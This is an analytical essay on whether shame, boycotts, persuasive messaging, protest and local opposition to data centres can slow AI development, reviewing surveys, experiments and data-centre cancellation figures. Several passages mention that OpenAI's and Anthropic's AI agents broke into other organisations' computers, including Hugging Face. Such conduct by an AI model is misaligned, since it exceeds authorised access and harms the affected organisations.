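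Workers had some reason to worry, because they judged one another in the same way. Almog asked some of the workers he rehired to rate other workers' records, and gave them a financial incentive to favour whoever would be most accurate. These raters still marked a worker down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

Embarrassment can have this effect even when no job is at stake. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half of them knew that the researcher would also discuss how much they had used AI compared with other people. The bonus depended only on accuracy, yet this half used the AI's suggestions 10% less and made more mistakes.

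Almog's experiments are the best evidence that shame can reduce reliance on AI as well as admissions of it. But his workers could not hide their reliance, because the software recorded each time they switched to the AI's suggestion. Someone who drafts a report with a chatbot at home can present it as her own work. Shame also didn't reduce how much the AI ran, since it produced a suggestion for every image whether or not the workers took it. A company charging for those suggestions would have earned the same amount.

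### When people can hide their use

Surveys suggest that many students conceal their use of AI. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) asked 338 university students about their own use and then about their peers'. About 60% admitted using AI themselves, but almost 90% said that their peers did, according to Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). The students most often said they used AI no more than one day a week, while their median estimate for other people was four to five days.

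The researchers used indirect questioning, which assumes that people will describe a friend's embarrassing behaviour more honestly than their own. They also asked a separate group to explain the gap, who said that students did not want to admit to using AI. Imas therefore thinks the true figure is close to 90%, though he acknowledges that nobody checked the students' computers.

As KQED points out, the students may instead have overestimated how much their peers use AI. Students often overestimate how much their classmates drink, too. A few people with ChatGPT open in a lecture are easier to notice than those who aren't using it. The separate group could only guess at the reason for the gap, so its answers don't show which explanation is right.

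Nguyen and Goto avoided this problem in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* by using a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless activities and another group the same list plus a sensitive one. People say only how many of the activities apply to them, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. The difference between the groups' averages estimates how common the sensitive activity is. By this measure, cheating with AI was almost three times as common as students admitted when asked directly.

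That is stronger evidence of hiding because it does not depend on guesses about other people. But cheating breaks university rules, so the students may have feared punishment more than disgrace.

Neither study can show whether shame also reduces use. Even if 90% of students use AI and only 60% admit it, even more might use it without the stigma. The studies do give campaigners reason to be wary of surveys that show a fall in reported use. If a campaign made AI more shameful, the share of people who admitted using it could fall while the share who used it rose. Shame could also distort comparisons between groups. Democrats report using AI at work more than Republicans do, and if they are also more embarrassed about it, the real difference could be larger.

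Interviews give a better idea of how people live with the shame. For *Stuck in a Spiral*, Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities. Students described closing tabs, dimming their screens and switching windows when a professor walked past. Eight said they would talk about their AI use in limited circumstances, such as with close friends or among people who already used AI openly.

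The students judged other people as well as themselves. One admitted silently judging classmates who used ChatGPT, and so would not use it in front of strangers. Another said a whole class had shamed its teacher for using AI to come up with ideas. Some felt bad even when the course rules allowed their use of AI. These interviews suggest that future programmers can feel the stigma against AI, although Dash considers programmers the main exception to it.

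Hamilton and colleagues found that students who felt ashamed of using AI often kept using it, and some compared their habit to an addiction. But everyone they interviewed used AI at least every couple of weeks. The sample therefore excluded any student who had quit completely out of shame, and the interviews can't be used to estimate how many such students there are. Hiding AI use may also reduce it a little, because a student who opens ChatGPT only when nobody can see her screen has fewer chances to use it.

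### Whether shame can keep up with growing use

The stigma may weaken as more people use AI. In Reif's study, hiring managers who used AI themselves were more favourable to others who used it. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people who regularly used language models increased their punishments less steeply as a worker's use of them rose. Using AI may make people more tolerant of it, or tolerant people may simply be more likely to use it.

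Imas expects the shame to fade within a few years. He compares AI to the calculator, which students use without embarrassment because schools have settled when it is allowed, and he remembers when people were ashamed of using Wikipedia. The experiment on doctors gives some reason to doubt this, because younger participants penalised AI use more than older ones did. If familiarity were enough to remove the stigma, younger participants would probably have penalised it less.

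So far, any deterrent effect has been small compared with the growth in use. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, an increase of 140%. These figures count someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week the same as someone who uses it all day. They also cover the whole world, so use could still have fallen among groups where the stigma is strong, such as artists.

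The total might have grown even faster without shame. Suppose shame reduces the number of users by 14%, the proportion by which the workers in Almog's study reduced their reliance on AI. This probably overstates the effect, since most people can hide their use and those workers could not. On this assumption, ChatGPT would have had about 1.4 billion weekly users in September 2026 without shame. The number of users had been growing by about 5% a month, so shame would have delayed its growth by about three months.

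### Shaming one company

Campaigners can also aim shame at a single company. Tesla is a useful comparison because many of its customers were Democrats who came to dislike its chief executive, Elon Musk. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly vehicle registrations in American counties with different shares of Democratic and Republican voters. It estimated that if Musk had stayed out of partisan politics, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, or at least a million more.

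Many of those customers seem to have bought a similar car from another company. The researchers estimated that Musk's politics raised other manufacturers' sales of electric and hybrid vehicles by 17% to 22%. They also found that the reaction against Musk had slowed California's progress towards its zero-emission vehicle target, which means some buyers gave up on fully electric cars. Stigma against one brand can therefore slightly reduce overall sales of a product, even if it mainly helps rival brands.

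Neighbours can see a Tesla parked outside, but few people know which chatbot someone uses, so fear of disapproval should put less pressure on ChatGPT's customers than on Tesla's. However, changing chatbots takes minutes and can cost nothing, so ChatGPT customers who do feel ashamed can leave much more easily than Tesla owners.

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given money to a committee supporting Trump. The boycott grew at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to give up its safeguards. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that 295% more Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on 28 February than on the day before, TechCrunch reported. Downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose by 51% that day.

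These estimates suggest that customers switched suppliers, though they can't show what each person did. Some who deleted ChatGPT may have given up chatbots, and some who downloaded Claude may have kept both. But people who were angry about OpenAI's politics had no reason to avoid a rival that had just defied the Pentagon. A subscription that moved from ChatGPT to Claude still helped pay for frontier development.

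A boycott of one company is easy to join because people can switch to an acceptable alternative. Someone who wants to avoid all AI has to give up something useful, and is more tempted to use it in secret. Boycotting one company can still change how it behaves. Within days of the Pentagon deal, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed it, and the company added terms against domestic surveillance.

The boycott does not seem to have slowed ChatGPT's growth for long. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, as the boycott was gaining support. From then until September, ChatGPT added about 43 million a month, up from about 36 million a month over the previous eleven months. If many people left for good, newcomers more than replaced them.

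## Whether an appealing message gets people to act

Campaigners who would rather persuade people than shame them face a different problem, because people can agree with a message and still not act on it. Signing a petition takes a minute, but changing a vote or joining a campaign is a much bigger step. Experiments show that messages about AI can change what people want from the government but have much less effect on their willingness to sign a petition. Almost none of the experiments track whether people later vote differently or join a campaign.

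### From agreeing to signing

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and willingness to act in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The Italian province of Bolzano helped fund the study, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

About seven in ten participants read one of three short speeches about AI and automation by an invented politician. The optimistic speech promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said either could happen and promised both kinds of policy. The rest read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that made the same three arguments.

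Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows by how many percentage points each speech changed those figures.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 |

In the main analysis, every change except the +0.8 was statistically significant. The pessimistic speech, which is the closest to what critics of AI say, made people want more from politicians but did not make them noticeably readier to sign anything, though the margin of error allows for a small rise of up to about 3 points. The balanced speech moved the two measures in opposite directions, which is a good reason not to treat poll support for regulation as a count of people who would campaign for it.

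About 43% of participants said they were willing to sign, but only 320 people, or about 3%, went on to sign on the website. The polling company did not let the researchers show the link until the end of the survey, so some people may have lost interest by then. Even so, campaigners would rarely have an easier setting, since participants had just spent about fifteen minutes thinking about the subject and only had to follow a link. The researchers could not tell which speech each signatory had read, so nobody knows whether any of the speeches affected how many people signed.

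The effects on opinion also faded. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no difference in policy views between people who had read different speeches. In the meantime, Trump had won the presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed, which could easily have made people forget one speech. Real campaigns repeat their message, so its effect might last longer, but they also compete with news like that.

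More encouragingly for campaigners, the pessimistic speech made people over 65 about 7 points more willing to sign a petition. It also made people who were not working or studying 5 points more willing, though the two groups overlap because many of these people were retired. The researchers examined a dozen groups, so this could be chance, but it is worth testing again because older people are the most likely to vote.

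### Whether politicising AI puts people off

Battiston and colleagues tested how people respond when a politician talks about AI. Willingness to sign fell only among people who had read something good about AI, and hearing that AI may turn out well is an obvious reason to feel less urgency. The speeches also named no party, and 84% of participants thought the survey had no political slant, so the experiment cannot show how people respond once AI is politically coded and voters know which side the politician is on. The results are therefore too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise.

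In the United States, the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness to sign by about 5 points. The drops in Germany and Italy were smaller and could be due to chance, as could the differences between the three countries. The drops were about twice as large among participants who made few mistakes in a test of what they had read as in the full sample, so inattention may have hidden part of the effect.

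The researchers think their results help explain why party leaders had said so little about AI. They think populists gain little from an extreme position when most voters hold a moderate one. By the 2026 midterms, candidates were advertising about data centres, so whatever had held politicians back in 2024 had become much weaker.

These findings may be more useful to the industry than to its critics, because they suggest that hopeful messages calm people down. Similarly, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for government subsidies to help people adopt the technology.

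### Jobs, children and extinction

A pause is popular when pollsters describe it in general terms. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, reports that 64% of American adults want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so a high number helps its case, and its question mentions safety but none of the drawbacks of a pause. Respondents' top reasons not to develop advanced AI were "replacement" and "extinction".

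Messages about extinction did much worse in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which looked for messages that would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

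Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked no higher than fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds, who were the most receptive to them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. None of the messages was about human control, which had wide support in both parties in the AP-NORC poll.

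Both surveys can be right. A mother may think extinction is the best reason not to build superhuman AI and still find a message about her daughter's job harder to ignore. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast AI could improve, and respond most to dangers that resemble something in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people react to AI in these ways.

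Their ranking also cannot show that warnings about extinction fail. Participants had to choose between messages, so one theme had to come first and another last, whether all six were effective or none were. The researchers' focus groups cast some doubt on the top-ranked theme. People cared deeply about jobs, but they often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics.

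Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wanted to find themes that could mobilise the public. Their evidence includes one measure of unprompted behaviour, Google searches for "AI regulation". These stayed close to zero through the best-known warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Searching for a topic is far from campaigning on it, but these people showed an interest without being paid to.

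A real incident may also make warnings about catastrophe more believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the hack, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing future risks as scaremongering.

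Engagious recommends starting with harms people already see, such as lost jobs and damage to children, then telling the Hugging Face story, and finally raising catastrophe. But it names no client and gives no sample size or scores. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, and instead argued that AI is dehumanising. The Hugging Face incident may therefore explain only part of the change in response. If the incident did change people's minds, the ranking from October 2025 may already be out of date, because existential risk was still hypothetical for nearly everyone then.

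The same groups disbelieved most of an optimistic script that promised longer lives, more food and a stronger economy. In the two earlier experiments, by contrast, hopeful messages reduced support for regulation. Americans may have become harder to reassure since then, or people may be more sceptical in a group discussion than alone at a screen.

None of this testing shows that a popular message would produce a pause. Engagious' participants supported measures such as government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" whether or not they feared catastrophe. Conservatives preferred such specific rules to "more regulation". Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and audits that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they concede that it could lead only to parental controls for chatbots. Most of the conservative men in the Engagious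 groups who worried that China would not restrain itself favoured a binding international agreement, which is the most encouraging result for supporters of a treaty.

### Appealing to the audience's values

The public is divided over outright moral condemnation of AI. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it. Moral reframing might appeal to some of these people.

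The best-known evidence for moral reframing comes from environmental politics. In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that reading about pollution as a threat to purity made conservatives more supportive of environmental protection and largely eliminated the usual difference between them and liberals.

A much larger study is less encouraging for campaigners. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team published a test of eleven ways to increase concern about climate change, with more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. One appealed to purity, loyalty and respect for authority. The most effective approach raised support for climate policy by only 2.6%. None of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less. Although the study was about climate change, it found a gap between opinion and action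 similar to the one in Battiston's experiment.

Tailoring a message may also do little to make it more persuasive. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which highly customised political messages written by AI worked no better than a single basic argument. Moral reframing appeals to a group's values and needs no personal data, so it could still work where such customisation fails. But if one good argument works nearly as well as a tailored one, campaigners can use it for every audience.

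The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to testing conservative language about AI. The institute, which promotes marriage and family life, asked American voters whether they agreed with statements by public figures. One of the two most popular statements was that AI is undermining the country's most cherished ideals. Only 32% of voters agreed with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. Patriotic criticism of AI can evidently be popular. But the statements differed in both their claims and the values they invoked, so voters may have liked the criticism and cared little about the patriotism.

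### When people distrust the messenger

A good argument may persuade fewer people if it comes from someone they associate with the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, with ChatGPT as the messenger. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job taken by an immigrant means one less for a citizen. ChatGPT then discussed the belief with them and tried to change their minds.

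Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views. Some of them also learned about Altman's politics. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party.

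Participants who received no warning moved away from their original belief by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read the longer warning moved by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share who gave up the belief completely was 34% without a warning and 22% with the longer one. People who read the longer warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. A general warning that AI can be biased made no detectable difference, so people seem to have reacted to the party and not just to the mention of bias.

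ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive power even when participants had good reason to associate it with their opponents. The loss supports advocates who want to keep their organisations from looking partisan, but the persuasion that remained counts against the fear that a message from opponents pushes people towards the opposite view. However, a chatbot can answer objections over several exchanges, unlike a headline about Bernie Sanders, and people may react more strongly to a politician they dislike than to software. The experiment also covered economic policy, so it offers only indirect evidence about campaigns to slow AI.

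The warnings are also worrying for organisations that rely on strict neutrality. DiGiuseppe and Robison were able to present the same man as a friend of either party using only facts. An opponent could likewise present a safety organisation as partisan if its staff had donated to one party or appeared in a photograph that linked them to it, even many years ago.

### Disruptive protest

Protesters can also put people off through their tactics. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested this with experiments on several causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. In one experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group that either marched peacefully or broke the law, for example by entering a testing laboratory. Average support for the group was 3.07 after the peaceful march and 2.60 after the illegal protest. Support was about the same, at 2.62,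 when the tactics were more extreme still, but participants identified less with the protesters.

The reaction depended little on people's politics. In five of the six experiments in the published paper, extreme tactics also reduced support for the cause itself. This weakens some activists' argument that the public can dislike their methods and still come to support their demands. The researchers attribute the effect to people feeling they have less in common with protesters when they find a protest immoral.

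The main purpose of disruptive protest is to get attention, which these experiments don't test. Every participant had to read about the protest, but outside the experiment a peaceful march may never make the news. Tactics that win publicity can also lose support, which the researchers call the activist's dilemma. One pause campaigner argues that a protest should be judged partly by how many new activists it attracts, and an experiment on ordinary readers cannot measure that. A few hundred committed recruits could help a small movement more than the mild approval of thousands.

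In later experiments, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg also found that radical tactics by one faction of a movement could increase support for a moderate faction, which looked more reasonable by comparison. PauseAI, which keeps its protests legal, could gain support this way from Pull The Plug's disruptions, but much less if the public could not tell the two groups apart.

### Voting and staying involved

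There is less evidence on voting, and most of it comes from hypothetical choices. In an earlier experiment by Borwein and colleagues, cited by Battiston and colleagues, promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. Voters may find it easier to blame a foreign factory than a computer program. But the experiment was run before AI became a major election issue, and people choosing between invented candidates have no party loyalty to overcome.

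Polls can also fail to predict how voters will react once something affects them. In The Argument, the elections analyst Lakshya Jain compares AI to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending it was unpopular, but they did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the court overturned it. Mass job losses could have a similar effect on the politics of AI. The comparison is limited because both sides of the abortion debate had spent decades organising. In the magazine's own poll, voters also opposed automation bans for most industries, though not for software engineering or manufacturing.

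The data-centre measures of November 2026 show that people will vote for restrictions on part of the AI industry. The results cannot show which message persuaded voters, because nobody assigned messages to them at random.

Hardly any experimental evidence exists on whether appealing messages lead to sustained action. In Battiston's follow-up, about half of the participants said they had become politically active on AI or would do so, but most meant talking to family, friends or colleagues. The surge in PauseAI volunteers after the Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because those people offered their time. But they were responding to an event and the news about it, and the figures don't show how many stayed. A campaign group could learn more by randomly splitting its mailing list in half, sending each half a different invitation, and counting how many people from each half came to a meeting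 and how many were still coming six months later.

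## Whether public hostility slows the building of AI

By late 2026, public hostility had helped to stop dozens of American data centres, but it had done little visible damage to the companies that train frontier systems. These companies were still attracting staff and money, and developers were starting new data centres at close to a record rate. OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some of their training that summer, after their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Miller expects stigma to deprive AI companies of talent, funding, suppliers and legal freedom, and events in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of each prediction.

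### Talent

A few people have left AI companies on moral grounds. Besides Coxon, who left Anthropic, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 in protest at its deal with the Pentagon. But the companies compete fiercely for the people who remain. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A shortage of workers caused by stigma would also raise pay, so high pay does not prove that stigma has failed to deter people. However, Meta was assembling a new laboratory at the time and wanted its rivals' best researchers, which is enough to explain the offers.

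A researcher who objects to her company's conduct can also move to a frontier company she trusts more. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that it had put new products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Pay and career prospects probably explain some of those moves. People who move for moral reasons still contribute to frontier development, as do the customers who swapped ChatGPT for Claude. Stigma could also be deterring graduates who never apply, and companies don't publish how many candidates turn them down or why.

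### Money

Investors show little sign of treating AI like tobacco. Construction Dive (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $697 billion on data centres in 2026. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may not get the money, but it evidently didn't expect the scandal to scare investors away.

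Technology shares fell after the midterms, and hostile voters were only part of the reason. Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* links the fall to worries that construction would slow because borrowing was becoming more expensive.

Customers could also reduce AI companies' income, but fast growth quickly makes up such losses. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion at the end of 2025 to over $40 billion by mid-August 2026, roughly doubling in 7.5 months. Suppose shame about using AI cut that revenue once by 14%, the proportion by which the freelancers Almog studied reduced their reliance on AI when an employer could see it. At the same growth rate, OpenAI would recover in log₂(1/0.86) × 7.5, or about 1.6, months.

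This calculation assumes that revenue falls as much as use, that revenue keeps growing at the same rate, and that the training budget follows revenue. The first and third assumptions exaggerate the effect of shame, because someone who uses a chatbot 14% less usually pays the same subscription, and investors pay for part of the training. The second understates the effect if growth slows. If revenue took two years to double, the same cut would delay the company by about five months.

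Stigma would matter much more if it also slowed growth, for example by discouraging new customers. The table shows how many months revenue would take to reach three targets. In the last column, the growth rate also falls by 14%, so each doubling takes 8.7 months.

| Revenue target | No stigma | One-off 14% cut | 14% cut and 14% slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 7.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
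| 4 times today's | 15.0 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| 16 times today's | 30.0 | 31.6 | 36.8 |

A one-off cut delays any target by 1.6 months, while slower growth causes longer delays for later targets, reaching almost seven months in the last row. Campaigners who rely on shame therefore need it to keep deterring each new group of potential customers, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### Chips, land and electricity

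Suppliers have not shunned the industry either. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier companies use, had $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter to July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Landowners also find the industry's offers hard to refuse. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) describes a site in Northern Virginia that a homebuilder had assembled for $51 million, planning to build about 500 homes, and that Amazon bought for $700 million.

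The suppliers that do hold AI companies back are mostly short of capacity. Axios quotes an executive at Hitachi Energy, the largest maker of transformers, as saying that 44% of data-centre leaders report waiting more than four years for a utility connection. The analysts Sightline Climate forecast that 30% to 50% of the American AI data centres due to open in 2026 would be late or cancelled, mainly because of shortages of power and electrical equipment (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Any count of delayed data centres therefore includes many that would have been late even without local opposition.

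Shortages can give opponents more influence, however. Developers have started building gas plants beside their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and those plants need air permits. State officials can delay the permits, so voters who elect a hostile governor can block the industry's main way around the shortage.

### How many data centres opponents have stopped

Several organisations count the data centres that meet local opposition, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts both the projects that opponents have blocked and those they have delayed. Fortune (2026) reported the 2025 total in May, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

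Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts only cancelled data center projects. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro counted two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers 2026. Another firm, Relae, also counts cancellations, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

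| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |
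| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

For the same three months, Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) says that Heatmap considers its own figure an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But the trackers agree that opponents stop far more projects than they did two years ago. Heatmap Pro also found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled.

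These totals still overstate how much computing capacity the industry has lost. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, examined an early Data Center Watch report and found that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects listed there as blocked or cancelled. Their developers had withdrawn them and proposed similar projects nearby. Permits and changes in regulation had delayed others.

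Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects in Relae's breakdown and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. So at least eleven failed because officials used ordinary planning powers, and opponents didn't have to make working on AI shameful.

Local decisions against data centres do not always hold. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and construction began weeks later. In Hill County, Texas, officials imposed a one-year ban on new data centres in rural areas, then rescinded it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

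### Who opposes them

Majorities in both parties oppose a local data centre, but Democrats feel more strongly. Court Leader's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026), a copy of a Gallup report, finds that 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans are strongly opposed. People in favour mostly mention the economy, and 55% of them cite jobs. Republican opposition looks weaker in a July poll for Politico about a data centre within three miles of home. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were opposed, compared with 33% of Trump's.

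Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. Data Center Watch found them in 49 states, and counted proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states, from legislators in both parties.

Politicians of both parties have followed. In Wisconsin's race for governor, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. According to Data Center Watch, cited by the Associated Press, 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor wanted stronger rules or restrictions, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. In the AP's own poll, about three-quarters of voters opposed a data centre in their community, but only about a quarter called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress. Candidates seem to have adopted a popular position that carried little political risk.

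### The pause in Texas

The largest restriction came from Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. On 3 August 2026, he ordered regulators to audit every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid before any more could proceed. He had earlier promoted Texas as the "epicenter of AI development". Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that Abbott was responding to requests for 474 gigawatts (GW) of power, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's demand has never gone much above 90 GW.

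National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* separates two pauses that news reports often confused. After the August order, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped studying a first group of large projects and stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts (MW) or more. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

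Both pauses spared much of the industry. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) notes that the grid pause does not apply to data centres that are under construction and have approval to connect, that generate their own power, or that are in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Many of the halted projects may not have gone ahead anyway. When ERCOT sorted its queue in September, it excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 GW, from the first group. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that a lot of the requested load would not come to Texas.

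Abbott's order shows that Republican leaders will restrict the industry when their own voters worry about electricity and water. Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026) reports that he still lost, 57% to 41%, to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who dismissed his September order as an "election year pause". She campaigned on a moratorium until Texas passes new laws to protect residents, but she will have to negotiate those laws with the Republicans who still control the state Senate.

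### From fewer sites to less training

Construction briefly slowed before the election. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to date the start of construction. Developers started 11.7 GW of capacity from April to June and 8.4 GW from July to September, a fall of 28%. But the lower figure was still 55% above the same quarter of 2025, and developers started another 4.6 GW in October. Three large buildings accounted for over a third of October's total, so the quarterly figures depend heavily on when a few projects begin.

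Developers had 58 GW of American data-centre capacity under construction in November, compared with 65 GW already operating. If every state stopped new projects but developers finished those under way, capacity would still rise by almost 90%. Data centres usually open about two years after the decision to build them, so the protests of 2026 should have their main effect around 2028.

By then the effect could be substantial. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause, including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Developers started 38 GW of construction in the past twelve months. If all nine states stopped new construction for a year, and their share of construction starts matched their share of planned capacity, the industry would start about 16 GW less, or roughly an eighth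 of all capacity now operating or under construction. That is close to an upper limit for a one-year pause, because several governors plan only conditional pauses and developers could build elsewhere.

OpenAI is unusually exposed because all its planned data centres are in states where the new governor supported a pause. But it can still use sites already under construction, rent computers from other companies and prioritise training over serving customers. Even a serious shortage of computing power would therefore hurt frontier training less than it hurt the industry as a whole, unless it lasted for years.

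There is little sign so far that construction is leaving the United States. InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) cites figures from the analysts DatacenterHawk, who found that companies leased a record 13.5 GW of data center capacity in North America in the third quarter, compared with 3.4 GW in Asia and the Pacific, 1.1 GW in Europe and 0.2 GW in the Middle East. Relative to market size, growth was fastest in the Middle East and slowest in North America, so construction could begin to move abroad if American pauses last.

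### State AI laws

States have also passed laws about AI itself, but none of the main ones limits training. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires companies that train the largest models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which Scott Wiener wrote after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047.

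New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, takes effect in January 2027. The state Senate passed it almost unanimously. The version legislators first approved would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul insisted on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

Republican states have mostly regulated how people use AI. A Texas law that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 forbids systems designed to encourage suicide or crime, among other things, but does not regulate the training of frontier models.

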